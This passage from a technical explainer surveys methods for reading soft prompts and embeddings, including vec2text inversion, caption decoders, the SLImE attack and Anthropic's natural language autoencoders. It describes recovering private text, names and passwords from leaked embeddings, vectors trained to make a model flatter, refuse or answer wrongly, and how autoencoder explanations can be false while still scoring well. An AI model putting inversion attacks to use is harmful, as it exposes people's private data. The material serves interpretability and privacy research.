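2. Condense these descriptions into a single instruction.
3. Give the instruction to the original model, without the soft prompt, and test it on new pictures.

As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure without the soft prompt in the first step. They measured detection with mAP (mean average precision), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a model for finding the right objects and drawing boxes in the right places. These are the averages over 20 picture collections:

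| What the model received | mAP |
|---|---|
| Class names only | 10.8 |
| Class names and hand-written instructions | 11.3 |
| Text from the procedure without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Text from the procedure with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| The soft prompt itself | 14.2 |
| The soft prompt itself, with the better of two positions | 14.7 |

The last row is somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose the position for each collection by looking at the test scores.

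SOFT2HARD's text beats class names by 1.7 points, but 1.4 of those points came from having the model describe the training pictures, which it could do without a soft prompt. The soft prompt added the other 0.3 points, about 8% of its own best improvement of 3.9. Without the control, the soft prompt would have seemed to account for all 1.7 points, or nearly half of that improvement.

Even the 0.3-point gain is uncertain. The soft prompt improved the text for ten collections, by 1.9 points on average, and made it worse for the other ten, by 1.4. Chance would tend to produce an even split if the soft prompt made no difference. The researchers believe that the gain is real but limited to subjects on which the model is weak, such as aerial pictures (up 4.1 points) and documents (up 2.6). The aerial gain is large compared with the control's score of 5.5, so it may well be real. But each category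 contains only two collections, and the scores come from single runs. When the researchers retrained soft prompts with different random seeds, the detection scores varied by an average of 28% of their mean.

The descriptions give some support to the researchers' view. In the examples the researchers show, the model mentioned finer details of the objects when the soft prompt was active.

### Moving the vectors and the description to another model

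A description that captured what a soft prompt does should be easier to move to another model than the vectors, since any language model can read text. The researchers tested both on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, without retraining anything. The raw vectors scored 11.6 on average and the descriptions 9.3. The vectors scored higher on 18 of the 20 collections, and on the other two both methods scored below 4. For lacrosse pictures, the vectors scored 17.1 and the description 7.1.

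The newer model scored 9.9 with class names alone, so the descriptions did slightly worse than no description. They did so even though the researchers used the better of two versions for each collection. (Another table in the study gives 10.7 for the transferred vectors instead of 11.6, which is still higher than either figure.)

The earlier control showed that the descriptions contained very little from the soft prompt. This explains their failure in a new model more simply than the researchers' suggestion that language can carry less information than the vectors. The researchers may be right, but the failure doesn't show how much a better description could carry.

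### Addition or multiplication?

The pictures make it hard to tell what the soft prompt contributed, so the researchers also ran a test without pictures. They used the soft prompts described earlier, which make a small Qwen3-VL model add or multiply a list of numbers.

When asked to elaborate on the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. Its answers changed completely when a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training. When asked for the task prompt with the numbers 53 and 93, the model answered "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?" for an addition prompt. Another question produced "Multiply 53 by 93."

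The study reports no control run without the soft prompt, and a model might well guess addition from two bare numbers. But the same numbers led to "sum" in one case and "multiply" in the other, which suggests the vectors caused the difference. The evidence would be clearer if both quotations answered the same question.

A model can't always describe a soft prompt that works well. The prompt for adding one-digit numbers gave the right answer 96% of the time, but the model most often misdescribed it as a task about continuing a sequence. This was an exception in Ramati and colleagues' experiments, where descriptions tended to improve with accuracy. The arithmetic test also shows that the vectors can be meaningful even when the model fails to describe them, since the question may have left out the context they need.

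### Training the vectors to fill a place in a sentence

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* changes the training to make soft prompts easier to describe. The experiments train each soft prompt to imitate a known instruction, such as "Be concise" in the earlier Gemma example, so a correct description of that soft prompt should mention conciseness. InSPEcT's reference descriptions were less direct because they described the task, not an instruction the soft prompt had learned to imitate.

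A soft prompt placed in the usual way, in front of the user's message, closed 97% of the gap between the model's normal responses and its responses to the instruction, but the model described the soft prompt poorly. Its best description was that the user had asked for a summary of the instruction "in a concise way", and another was just "Rewrite."

The model also failed to describe a soft prompt for answering in Spanish. It wrote every description in Spanish, but never stated the instruction. A reader could still guess the instruction, but only by inferring it from the model's behaviour. This is a general difficulty with asking a model about an active soft prompt, since the prompt also affects the answer.

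The alternative is to train the vectors inside short sentences such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." and "You should ___." The sentence already gives the command, so the vectors only need to supply its content. The prompt for conciseness trained this way closed 99% of the gap, and every description was right, including "Be concise." The Spanish prompt produced the English sentence "Please respond in Spanish." *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the method also works for a prompt that causes wrong answers.

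The proposed explanation is that ordinary soft prompts are off-manifold, meaning they are unlike the vectors the model normally processes. To test this, the study used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a model's internal vectors using a small number of learned features. In a middle layer, the autoencoder's error was about 50 times higher for the ordinary conciseness prompt than for random tokens. Training in sentences brought the error close to the level for random tokens.

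The written instruction "Be concise" activated 532 features in that layer. The ordinary soft prompt also activated 5 of them, and the one trained in sentences activated 36 (7%), including features for brevity and short answers. A soft prompt can therefore have nearly the same effect as an instruction while sharing few of its internal features.

These two instructions are easy cases because a short text that works is known to exist. The study also included a harder target, a literary, theatrical style produced by changing the model's internal vectors directly. The soft prompt trained in sentences closed 66% of the gap to this style. Its descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos" (the name seems to be invented). These suggest a writer or character with a strong voice, but there is no original instruction to check them against, and some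 of the details are clearly made up.

The method also has to be in place before training, so it can't make an existing soft prompt readable, which is what InSPEcT tries to do.

### Asking a model to define a new word

A closely related method teaches a model a new word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed adding an entry to the vocabulary, using it in ordinary sentences and training only its vector. The new word is much like a single-vector soft prompt, but the model can refer to it by name. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) trained such words in Gemma 3 4B on requests like "Give me a ___ answer", followed by answers that were, for example, short, flattering or wrong.

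They then asked the model for synonyms of each word, and put twelve open-ended questions to it about what the word meant. A second model, Gemini, condensed the answers to the questions into a longer description. To test a synonym or description, Hewitt and colleagues put it in the request in place of the new word and measured how much of the change in behaviour it reproduced. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples:

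| Behaviour | Starting word | New word | Long description | Best synonym | Most common synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | accurate | 36% | 39% | 24% | detailed, extensive, lengthy |
| Short text | accurate | 105% | 110% | 58% | exact, precise, accurate |
| One sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | 86% | statement, declaration, record |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | 5% | solitary, lone, isolated |
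| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | 33% | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon |
| Refusal | single | 95% | 76% | 44% | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | 24% | small, tiny, little |

On average, the new words reached 92% and the long descriptions 83%. Both did far better than InSPEcT's descriptions did as prompts, although the behaviours here are simpler and easier to request in words.

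A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The description for wrong answers includes instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It scored 127%, which apparently means it made the answers worse than the new word did. Because the test uses a single score for wrongness, it can't distinguish a plausible mistake from gibberish.

The long description isn't purely the model's own account either. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini partly inferred the meaning of the "like" word from how often Gemma used "like" in its answers. As with the descriptions in Spanish, the instruction could be inferred from the behaviour.

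Some synonyms work without making sense to people. In an informal test, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produces one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average and also shortened Gemini's. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Another of their examples is "unrivaled" for flattery.

Several of the synonyms may instead come from the words the vectors started at. The vector for short text started at "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The vectors for flattery and for frequent "like" both started at "single", and their synonyms included "unrivaled", "solitary" and "lone". These synonyms of the starting word seem to have remained through training, much as starting tokens remain the nearest words to a soft prompt. "Precise" may shorten an answer because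 of its ordinary meaning. Asking the model for synonyms of each vector before training would show which ones were already there.

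## What does a trained decoder recover, and what does it add?

A trained decoder can recover a lot from an embedding, sometimes the exact text that was embedded. Where the embedding doesn't specify a detail, the decoder supplies one that was common in its training texts, and the wording doesn't show which details came from the embedding.

A search such as PEZ starts from nothing for each new vector, with only the score to follow. A decoder has already trained on thousands or millions of vectors together with the texts that belong to them, so it writes fluently whatever vector it receives. Training makes the right text as probable as possible given its vector, and the probabilities that result roughly follow Bayes' rule:

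p(text | vector) ∝ p(vector | text) · p(text)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor p(vector | text) measures how well the vector fits the text, and p(text) is the decoder prior, which depends only on the training texts. The fit determines the decoder's output if the vector fits one text far better than any other, but the prior determines it if two texts fit equally well. Suppose a vector fits "a kitchen with a wooden table" and "a kitchen with a metal table" equally well, and nine in ten tables in the training captions were wooden. The decoder will then write "wooden" nine times out of ten, or every time if it always takes the most probable word.

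### How vec2text guesses and corrects

Vec2text, the text-only system from Morris and colleagues, limits the influence of the prior by checking each guess against the encoder:

1. **First guess.** A language model with about 235 million parameters receives the target vector e and writes a text.
2. **Re-embedding.** The encoder turns that guess into a vector of its own, ê.
3. **Comparison.** Subtracting gives e − ê, which shows how far off the guess is and in which direction.
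4. **Correction.** A second model receives e, ê, e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new text. Small networks spread each of the three vectors over 16 input positions, so a 32-token guess makes an input of 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 positions.
5. **Repetition.** Steps 2 to 4 run up to 50 times. The most thorough setting keeps several candidates in each round and continues from those closest to e.

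One of the test texts was the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article about the artist Nabo Gass. The guesses developed like this:

| Round | Cosine | Date of birth | Birthplace | Described as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | an artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | a German painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist |
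| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist |

The name was right in the first round, and it is much too rare to have come from the prior. The first date and town look like filler, because such articles usually open with a date and a place. The birthplace was still wrong in the second round, at a cosine of 0.99. The last round only added a comma.

In the original 2023 experiments, the first guess was never exactly right for 32-token Wikipedia passages. Fifty rounds of correction raised the exact matches to 40.6%, and keeping several candidates raised them to the 92% mentioned earlier. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, vec2text recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages but only 8.0% of passages about 81 tokens long. From clinical notes with made-up patient names, it recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the notes. It changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson",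 an error nobody could spot without the original.

Two tests suggest that the text comes mainly from the vector. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector without access to the embedding of its own guess, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector. When they replaced the first guess with random tokens, 50.0% of texts were exact after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% from the normal start. The starting text therefore made almost no difference, unlike in PEZ, where part of a starting caption remained after the search.

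In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiment and recovered 94% of the passages. They also tried leaked passwords, which are harder to predict from a prior. Without any training on passwords, a decoder for the OpenAI model recovered 36% of easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. The easy ones contain ordinary words and names, which a prior could help recover, but it could hardly have supplied the digits as well.

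That decoder had trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages. A decoder trained for 32-token passages had recovered 60.9% from the same OpenAI model's vectors, so the vectors held information that the first decoder missed. A failed recovery is therefore weak evidence that an embedding lacks the information.

### Commercial embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes applied vec2text to two newer commercial models, from OpenAI and Mistral, and to GTR-base, the older open model from the Wikipedia experiments. They used 800 texts of each kind, all between 60 and 80 characters long, with at most five rounds of correction and one candidate per round. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

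| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The prior alone can't produce these matches, because a decoder that ignored the vector would write the same sentence every time, and the 800 test texts differ. But the prior may well explain part of the differences between rows. Many health questions share openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder can complete with little information from the vector, while code differs from the web passages in the decoder's training data. The paraphrases keep the meaning of the general instructions but change the wording, and their scores are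 lower in all three columns.

Elaasar and Lopes point out that they ran no test with shuffled vectors or with no vector, so their results don't distinguish what the decoder recovered from what it added. This matters most for their looser measure, BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context. All the prose scored above 87 out of 100, but English sentences can score high even when they have little in common.

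The OpenAI vectors are also the longest of the three, at 1,536 numbers, but length alone doesn't explain their higher scores. The models differ in many other ways, and GTR-base's shorter vectors beat Mistral's on one measure of the paraphrases.

Vec2text also needs a separately trained model for each encoder and many queries to that encoder, as Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) note in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. It does poorly on texts longer than 128 tokens, according to *ctELM* (2026), which trains a language model to decode embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts.

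### From a CLIP vector to a caption

A decoder for image vectors can work in much the same way as vec2text's first guess. Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021), in *ClipCap*, connected CLIP's image encoder g to GPT-2. A small network F turns the image vector into ten vectors of the size that GPT-2 uses for words:

p₁, …, p₁₀ = F(g(x))

GPT-2 treats these as the beginning of a text and continues it with a caption. Training on captioned pictures adjusts F alone in one version and both F and GPT-2 in the other.

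CIDEr, a standard score for captions, counts the phrases a caption shares with human captions of the same picture and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. On MS COCO, the frozen version scored 113.1 and the adjusted version 108.4. A more elaborate system from the same period, which also used object labels, scored 124.1.

The captions include details that no image vector could contain. For a photograph of a bedroom, the version with an adjusted GPT-2 wrote "The property is on the market for £ 1". Its training captions came from the web and included property advertisements. For the same photograph, the version with a frozen GPT-2 wrote that one of the bedrooms had become a living room. For another picture, one version described a student watching a video on a laptop, and the other described a boy playing a video game. Both versions received the same CLIP vector for each picture, so the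 disagreement must come from the decoders.

Omissions are ambiguous as well. ClipCap's caption left out a bicycle next to a train, and Mokady and colleagues say that CLIP doesn't perceive the bicycle. They may be right, but the decoder could also have omitted the bicycle even though the vector encoded it. A separate bicycle classifier trained on CLIP vectors would help to decide between these explanations.

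Even the ten vectors that connect CLIP to GPT-2 don't only describe the picture. When Mokady and colleagues looked up the words nearest to each vector, the version with a fine-tuned GPT-2 gave some relevant ones, such as "motorcycle". The version with a frozen GPT-2 gave essentially unreadable lists, and many of its vectors were the same for different pictures. These shared vectors steer GPT-2 towards writing captions, so they are part of what the decoder adds, even though GPT-2 receives them as part of the image input.

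### Decoders trained only on text

ClipCap needs captioned images for training, but CapDec (Nukrai, Mokady and Globerson, 2022) and DeCap (2023) need only captions. CLIP's text encoder embeds each caption, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the caption from that vector. After training, the decoder receives an image vector instead.

This swap would be easy if images and their captions had the same embeddings, but the modality gap keeps them apart. Most text-trained captioners deal with this by adding random noise during training, as *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) explains. CapDec works this way. For a caption t, the decoder receives

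f(t) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

so each entry of the vector gets its own random error with standard deviation σ. The decoder learns to write the same caption for a whole cloud of vectors around f(t), which makes it more tolerant when an image vector arrives instead.

A rough calculation shows which differences between captions the noise hides. If a text vector and its image vector both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.3, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.3), or about 1.18, apart. In 512 dimensions the noise has a length of about σ√512, or 22.6σ, so a σ of 0.05 moves the text vector about that far, though in a random direction. Along any single direction the noise is only about 0.05, so captions whose vectors are 0.3 apart stay easy to distinguish, but those 0.05 apart become hard to distinguish. When captions are that close, training rewards the decoder for writing the more common one, which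 increases its reliance on the prior.

*Grounding in the Dark* (2026), a study of finding moments in videos, describes a variant called C3. C3 subtracts the average text vector from every text vector during training, and the average image vector from every image vector after training. In the earlier simplified example of the modality gap, this would remove the entries of −0.6 and +0.6 that only marked the type of input.

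DeCap moves the image vector instead. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DeCap*, keep the vectors m₁, …, m_N of a large collection of captions in a memory. They replace the image vector v with a weighted average of those caption vectors:

v′ = Σ wᵢ mᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(mᵢ · v / τ) / Σₖ exp(mₖ · v / τ)

With τ = 1/100, a caption with a cosine of 0.30 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.29, so the closest captions count far more than the rest. The decoder then receives v′, rescaled to length 1. On MS COCO the alternatives compared as follows:

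| What produces the caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Decoder, given the image vector directly | 25.7 |
| No decoder, only the closest caption in the collection | 53.4 |
| Decoder, given the vector of that closest caption | 62.9 |
| Decoder, given the weighted average | 91.2 |
| ClipCap, trained on pictures with captions | 113.1 |

The method in the second row gets more than half of DeCap's score by returning an existing sentence about another picture. Such a sentence can fit the new picture well and still contain details found only in the original.

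The weighted average can also add content before decoding begins. If most captions near a photograph of a kitchen mention a wooden table, their average will lean towards "wooden table", even if the photograph's own vector does not. DeCap's output therefore depends on both the text used to train the decoder and the text in the memory.

Li and colleagues' other experiments show how much these collections matter. CIDEr fell to 42.1 when captions from the web replaced MS COCO's own, and to 31.9 when sentences from novels did. A decoder that used captions from another collection, Flickr30K, for both training and memory scored 44.4. Putting MS COCO captions into its memory raised this to 63.1 without retraining. CLIP's image vectors were the same throughout, so none of these scores should be treated as a measure of what the vectors contain. Much of the difference is probably style, because CIDEr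 is higher for captions phrased like MS COCO's.

Both approaches are still in use. *One Patch to Caption Them All* (2025) compares a memory of texts with noise training as leading ways to bridge the gap between text and image vectors. Other recent methods generate synthetic images from the training captions so the decoder can train on image vectors.

*Generative Embedding Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) gives a better idea of how much a current decoder can get out of one image vector. The team trained a small language model to answer questions about a picture from its vector alone, for seven embedding models and with 900 test questions. Overall scores ranged from 28.3% for CLIP to 33.2% for the largest recent model, while a vision-language model given the pictures themselves scored 84.3%. From CLIP vectors, the decoder correctly answered 58.0% of questions about natural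 images, 13.0% of those about text in a scene and 13.7% of those about documents. Many of the natural-image questions have only two possible answers, so guessing could account for part of the 58.0%.

The decoder's training method again made a large difference. In an earlier version of the test, fully training the language model gave 57.0%, while training only a small add-on, which takes less compute, gave 38.0% from the same vectors.

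### Tags first, then a sentence

The decoders described so far turn a vector directly into a sentence, which makes it hard to see where a word came from. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, split the task into stages that a reader can inspect. Their privacy attack, SLImE, assumes that someone has obtained image vectors from a company's embedding service and wants to know what the pictures showed.

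The first stage translates the stolen vectors into the space of a model that the attacker controls. A single matrix W does this, and the attacker finds it by least squares from pictures embedded by both models:

minimize ‖E_A − E_V W‖², which gives W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

Each row of E_V is a picture's vector from the company's model, and the corresponding row of E_A is the same picture's vector from the attacker's model. The next stage ranks a large set of tags from human captions in MS COCO, such as "wooden table" or "track lighting", against the translated vector and keeps the top ten. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, then turns the ten tags into captions without access to the vector.

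| Stage | What comes from the embedding | What the stage can add |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The picture's position relative to other pictures | Patterns from the pictures used to fit W |
| Tag retrieval | The ranking of the tags | Phrases typical of MS COCO, and always ten of them, however little the vector contains |
| Writing | Nothing beyond the ten tags | Grammar, sizes, positions and relationships |

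Chen and colleagues tested vectors from CLIP, Gemini, Cohere and Nomic. They scored the captions with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. These are the scores against human captions for 500 pictures from another collection, nocaps. Half of its pictures are fairly similar to MS COCO's, and half show kinds of object that MS COCO's labels don't cover:

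| Vectors from | Similar pictures | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| Gemini | 38.2 | 35.0 |
| Cohere | 38.7 | 36.1 |
| Nomic | 34.9 | 32.1 |

Three of the four scores are almost equal, and they hold up fairly well on unfamiliar objects. They can be compared with what perfect tags would give. Chen and colleagues extracted tags from the human captions of MS COCO pictures, and the text DeepSeek wrote from those tags scored 54.4. With the same tags, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5 and MiniMax-M1 scored 43.0. Changing only the writing model therefore moved the score by up to about 17.5 points, far more than changing the embedding model did.

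The retrieved tags were seldom exactly right, with F1 scores below 0.25. F1 combines the share of retrieved tags that are right with the share of right tags that the method found. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted a tag as correct if it was among the 50 tags closest to a correct one. By that standard, the tags agreed well with those retrieved from the attacker's own vectors of the same pictures, with F1 reaching 0.8, but much less well with tags from human captions. A tag can meet this standard and still be wrong about the picture. For example, "metal table" might well be among the 50 tags closest to "wooden table".

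One of the study's conclusions looks too strong. Chen and colleagues report a ROUGE-L above 20 even when the attacker fits W with a single picture, and they conclude that one leaked data point is enough to make embeddings vulnerable. In that case the inverse in the formula doesn't exist, and the usual replacement, the Moore–Penrose inverse, gives W = e_Vᵀ e_A / ‖e_V‖². For any new vector v, the translation is then

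v W = ((v · e_V) / ‖e_V‖²) e_A

This is always the same vector e_A, only longer or shorter. After rescaling to length 1, every picture with a positive dot product gets the same ten tags, and so essentially the same captions. If Chen and colleagues used this solution, a fixed text scores about 20 without any information about the picture. With 10,000 pictures, the score rose to nearly 50, measured against captions that DeepSeek wrote from the human tags. The rise is good evidence of recovery, and the first 20 points are a rough estimate of the prior.

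Chen and colleagues also show the stages for one photograph of a kitchen. People described it as having a wooden table, black chairs and metal shelves. The ten tags from its translated Gemini vector included "kitchen table", "open kitchen" and "counter space", but none mentioned wood. From these tags, the language model DeepSeek wrote "The kitchen area features a large table", adding the size itself. If it had written "wooden" instead of "large", the word would have been correct but still a guess.

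In an extension of the attack, an image generator draws a rough picture from the translated vector, and a vision-language model then describes the picture. For the same kitchen, the description included a potted plant on the table. The list of objects from the original photograph contains no plant, so the image generator or the vision-language model probably added it.

### Estimating what the decoder added

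To estimate the prior, researchers can give the decoder a vector that contains nothing about the picture and see what it still gets right. Li and colleagues did this in the *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, using vectors from a Qwen embedding model:

| What the decoder received with the question | Score |
|---|---|
| The picture's own vector | 32.9% |
| Another picture's vector | 21.1% |
| A vector of zeros | 20.3% |
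| No vector, with a decoder trained on text alone | 22.0% |

The decoder could thus earn nearly two thirds of its score from the questions alone. About 12 points depended on having the right vector.

The shuffled vectors in the second row make a fairer test than zeros or noise. A decoder may respond in unusual ways to an unnatural vector, but a shuffled vector is a normal one from the wrong picture. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) uses shuffling for the same reason when it decodes sentences from brain recordings. That study also adds a language model's score, with an adjustable weight, to the evidence from the brain. The best weight fell as the researchers combined more recordings, so the decoder relied less on the language model's prior as the evidence improved.

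An overall score doesn't show which words of a caption to believe. For that, the same comparison has to look at one claim at a time. Suppose an image vector clearly supports "kitchen" and "person", and a decoder writes "a person in a kitchen with a wooden table". Someone then generates 100 captions under each of four conditions and counts how often each claim appears. The numbers are made up:

| Claim | Own vector | Mean of all image vectors | Shuffled vectors | Only the tags "kitchen" and "person" |
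|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 96% | 3% | 4% | 100% |
| person | 90% | 48% | 40% | 100% |
| wooden table | 35% | 3% | 2% | 33% |

The mean vector shows what the decoder writes about an average picture. Here it mentions a person almost half the time, so "person" is weaker evidence about this picture than "kitchen", even though both are right. (The mean may be an unnatural vector itself, which is a reason to run the shuffled test as well.)

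"Wooden table" passes both of these tests. It appears in 35% of captions with the picture's own vector and in only 2% with shuffled ones, which seems to show that the table is in the vector. The last column shows otherwise. A decoder that knows only about a kitchen and a person mentions a wooden table 33% of the time. Logarithms split the effect into two parts:

log₂(35/2) = log₂(33/2) + log₂(35/33)

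4.13 bits ≈ 4.04 bits + 0.09 bits

Almost all of the increase comes from knowing that the picture shows a person in a kitchen. At most 0.09 bits could be specific evidence of a wooden table, and even that may be noise. The two percentages differ by 2 points, and with 100 captions per condition, the standard error of that difference is nearly 7 points.

This only works if the tags go to the same language model, since SLImE's results show how much language models differ in what they write. With SLImE this is simple, because the language model receives only tags. With DeCap, one could decode the text vector of "a person in a kitchen", or shuffle vectors only among pictures of people in kitchens. If "wooden table" appears as often for kitchens without one as for kitchens with one, it comes from the prior.

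It is also possible to avoid the writer altogether. Tijūnaitytė, van der Plas and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Language Alignment of Multimodal Embeddings Towards Explainable Predictions*, train a network that maps embeddings of places on Earth into a text encoder's space. They then rank the places by their similarity to a description such as a warm, sunny climate, and compare the ranking with measured temperatures. If k of N places really fit the description, and a share a of the top k are correct, their score is

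I = (a − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For wooden tables, suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures contain one and that 120 of the top 200 are correct. Then a = 0.6, chance gives 0.2, and I = 0.5. The vectors would hold some information about wooden tables in general, though the score couldn't show whether one particular caption was right to mention one.

### Recovered detail that a model may not use

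A recovery that clearly beats these baselines proves that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, Vec2text recovered the comma in Nabo Gass's date of birth, but a search engine built on the same embeddings would have little use for the comma.

Experiments on protecting embeddings suggest that much recovered detail is of this kind. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to text vectors, search quality fell by about 2%, while the BLEU score of the recovered texts fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rounded each number in the vectors to 8 bits. On one collection of arguments, search quality stayed at 0.281 while BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0. On a collection of short questions, BLEU fell less, from 35.9 to 27.3, again with no loss in search quality.

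The simplest explanation is that search relies only on a vector's broad position, while exact recovery also needs fine detail. But the decoders were trained only on clean vectors, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a decoder trained on noisy vectors might recover more. Some of the detail may therefore have survived the noise and still affected the search results.

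## Does accurate reconstruction show that the text is true?

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a text is true. A decoder can write fluently about things that aren't in its vector. A second model could check for this by trying to rebuild the vector from the text alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must somehow carry most of what the vector contains.

Vec2text does a similar check by re-embedding each guess, but it uses the original encoder, which never changes. No such encoder exists for a vector from the middle of a language model, because the model produced that vector while reading some other text and would produce a different one while reading a description of the vector. Researchers therefore have to train the second model, and that model can learn to use whatever the first model writes, including false statements.

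### How a natural language autoencoder works

The main method based on this idea is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It describes activations, which are the vectors that a language model computes at each layer for each token.

An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word vector in a fixed prompt, and writes a description a few paragraphs long. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a vector. Training has three stages:

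1. **Collecting activations.** The model under study reads a large number of texts, and the researchers save its activations at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. **Warm start.** Claude reads each text up to the chosen token and guesses which features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses when given the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation when given the guesses. Claude never receives the activation itself.
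3. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes new descriptions, and training makes those with a small reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average of all activations, then

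FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose that always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.5, and the NLA gives 0.2. The FVE is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. These scores don't measure what share of the NLAs' statements were true, because the formula only compares vectors.

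### Why the score can't favour true words

Suppose that someone swaps "dog" and "fox" in everything the verbalizer writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. Every rebuilt vector is the same as before. The same holds for any reversible rewriting s of the descriptions:

AR(s⁻¹(s(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

Here AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. A pair that writes true descriptions and a pair that systematically writes false ones can therefore have the same reconstruction error. If an NLA's descriptions are true, something other than the error must have made them true, such as the English both models had already learned, the guesses in the warm start, or the penalty for drifting from those guesses.

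Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable or related to the activation's content. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up.

The argument would apply equally to image vectors, but the experiments in this section all use language models reading text. Nobody seems to have published an NLA for image vectors yet. The closest work is probably *Vision‑Language‑Vision Auto‑Encoder* (2025), which connects an image encoder to a frozen image generator through a space of language representations, and adds a language model afterwards. It is meant to train captioners cheaply, not to check what an encoder represents.

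### What Anthropic checked

Nobody fully knows what an activation encodes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading. A smaller Claude model split the descriptions into claims and compared each one with the text. For the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about particular people, places or things, and 24% of claims about finer details such as quotations.

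The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a plausible source that the text didn't mention. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout reinforcement learning, while reconstruction improved.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But it also warns that explanations can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers read them for themes rather than single claims, and place more weight on claims that recur. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described each of a text's last ten tokens separately, claims that appeared in several descriptions were more often true.

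The reconstructor was only slightly useful for telling true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim from a description raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one, but both differences were noisy.

The better evidence that NLA descriptions reflect something real comes from experiments that don't rely on the score. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model switched to the new rhyme in about half the attempts.

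That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference produced more odd numbers, even though the edit mentioned no number.

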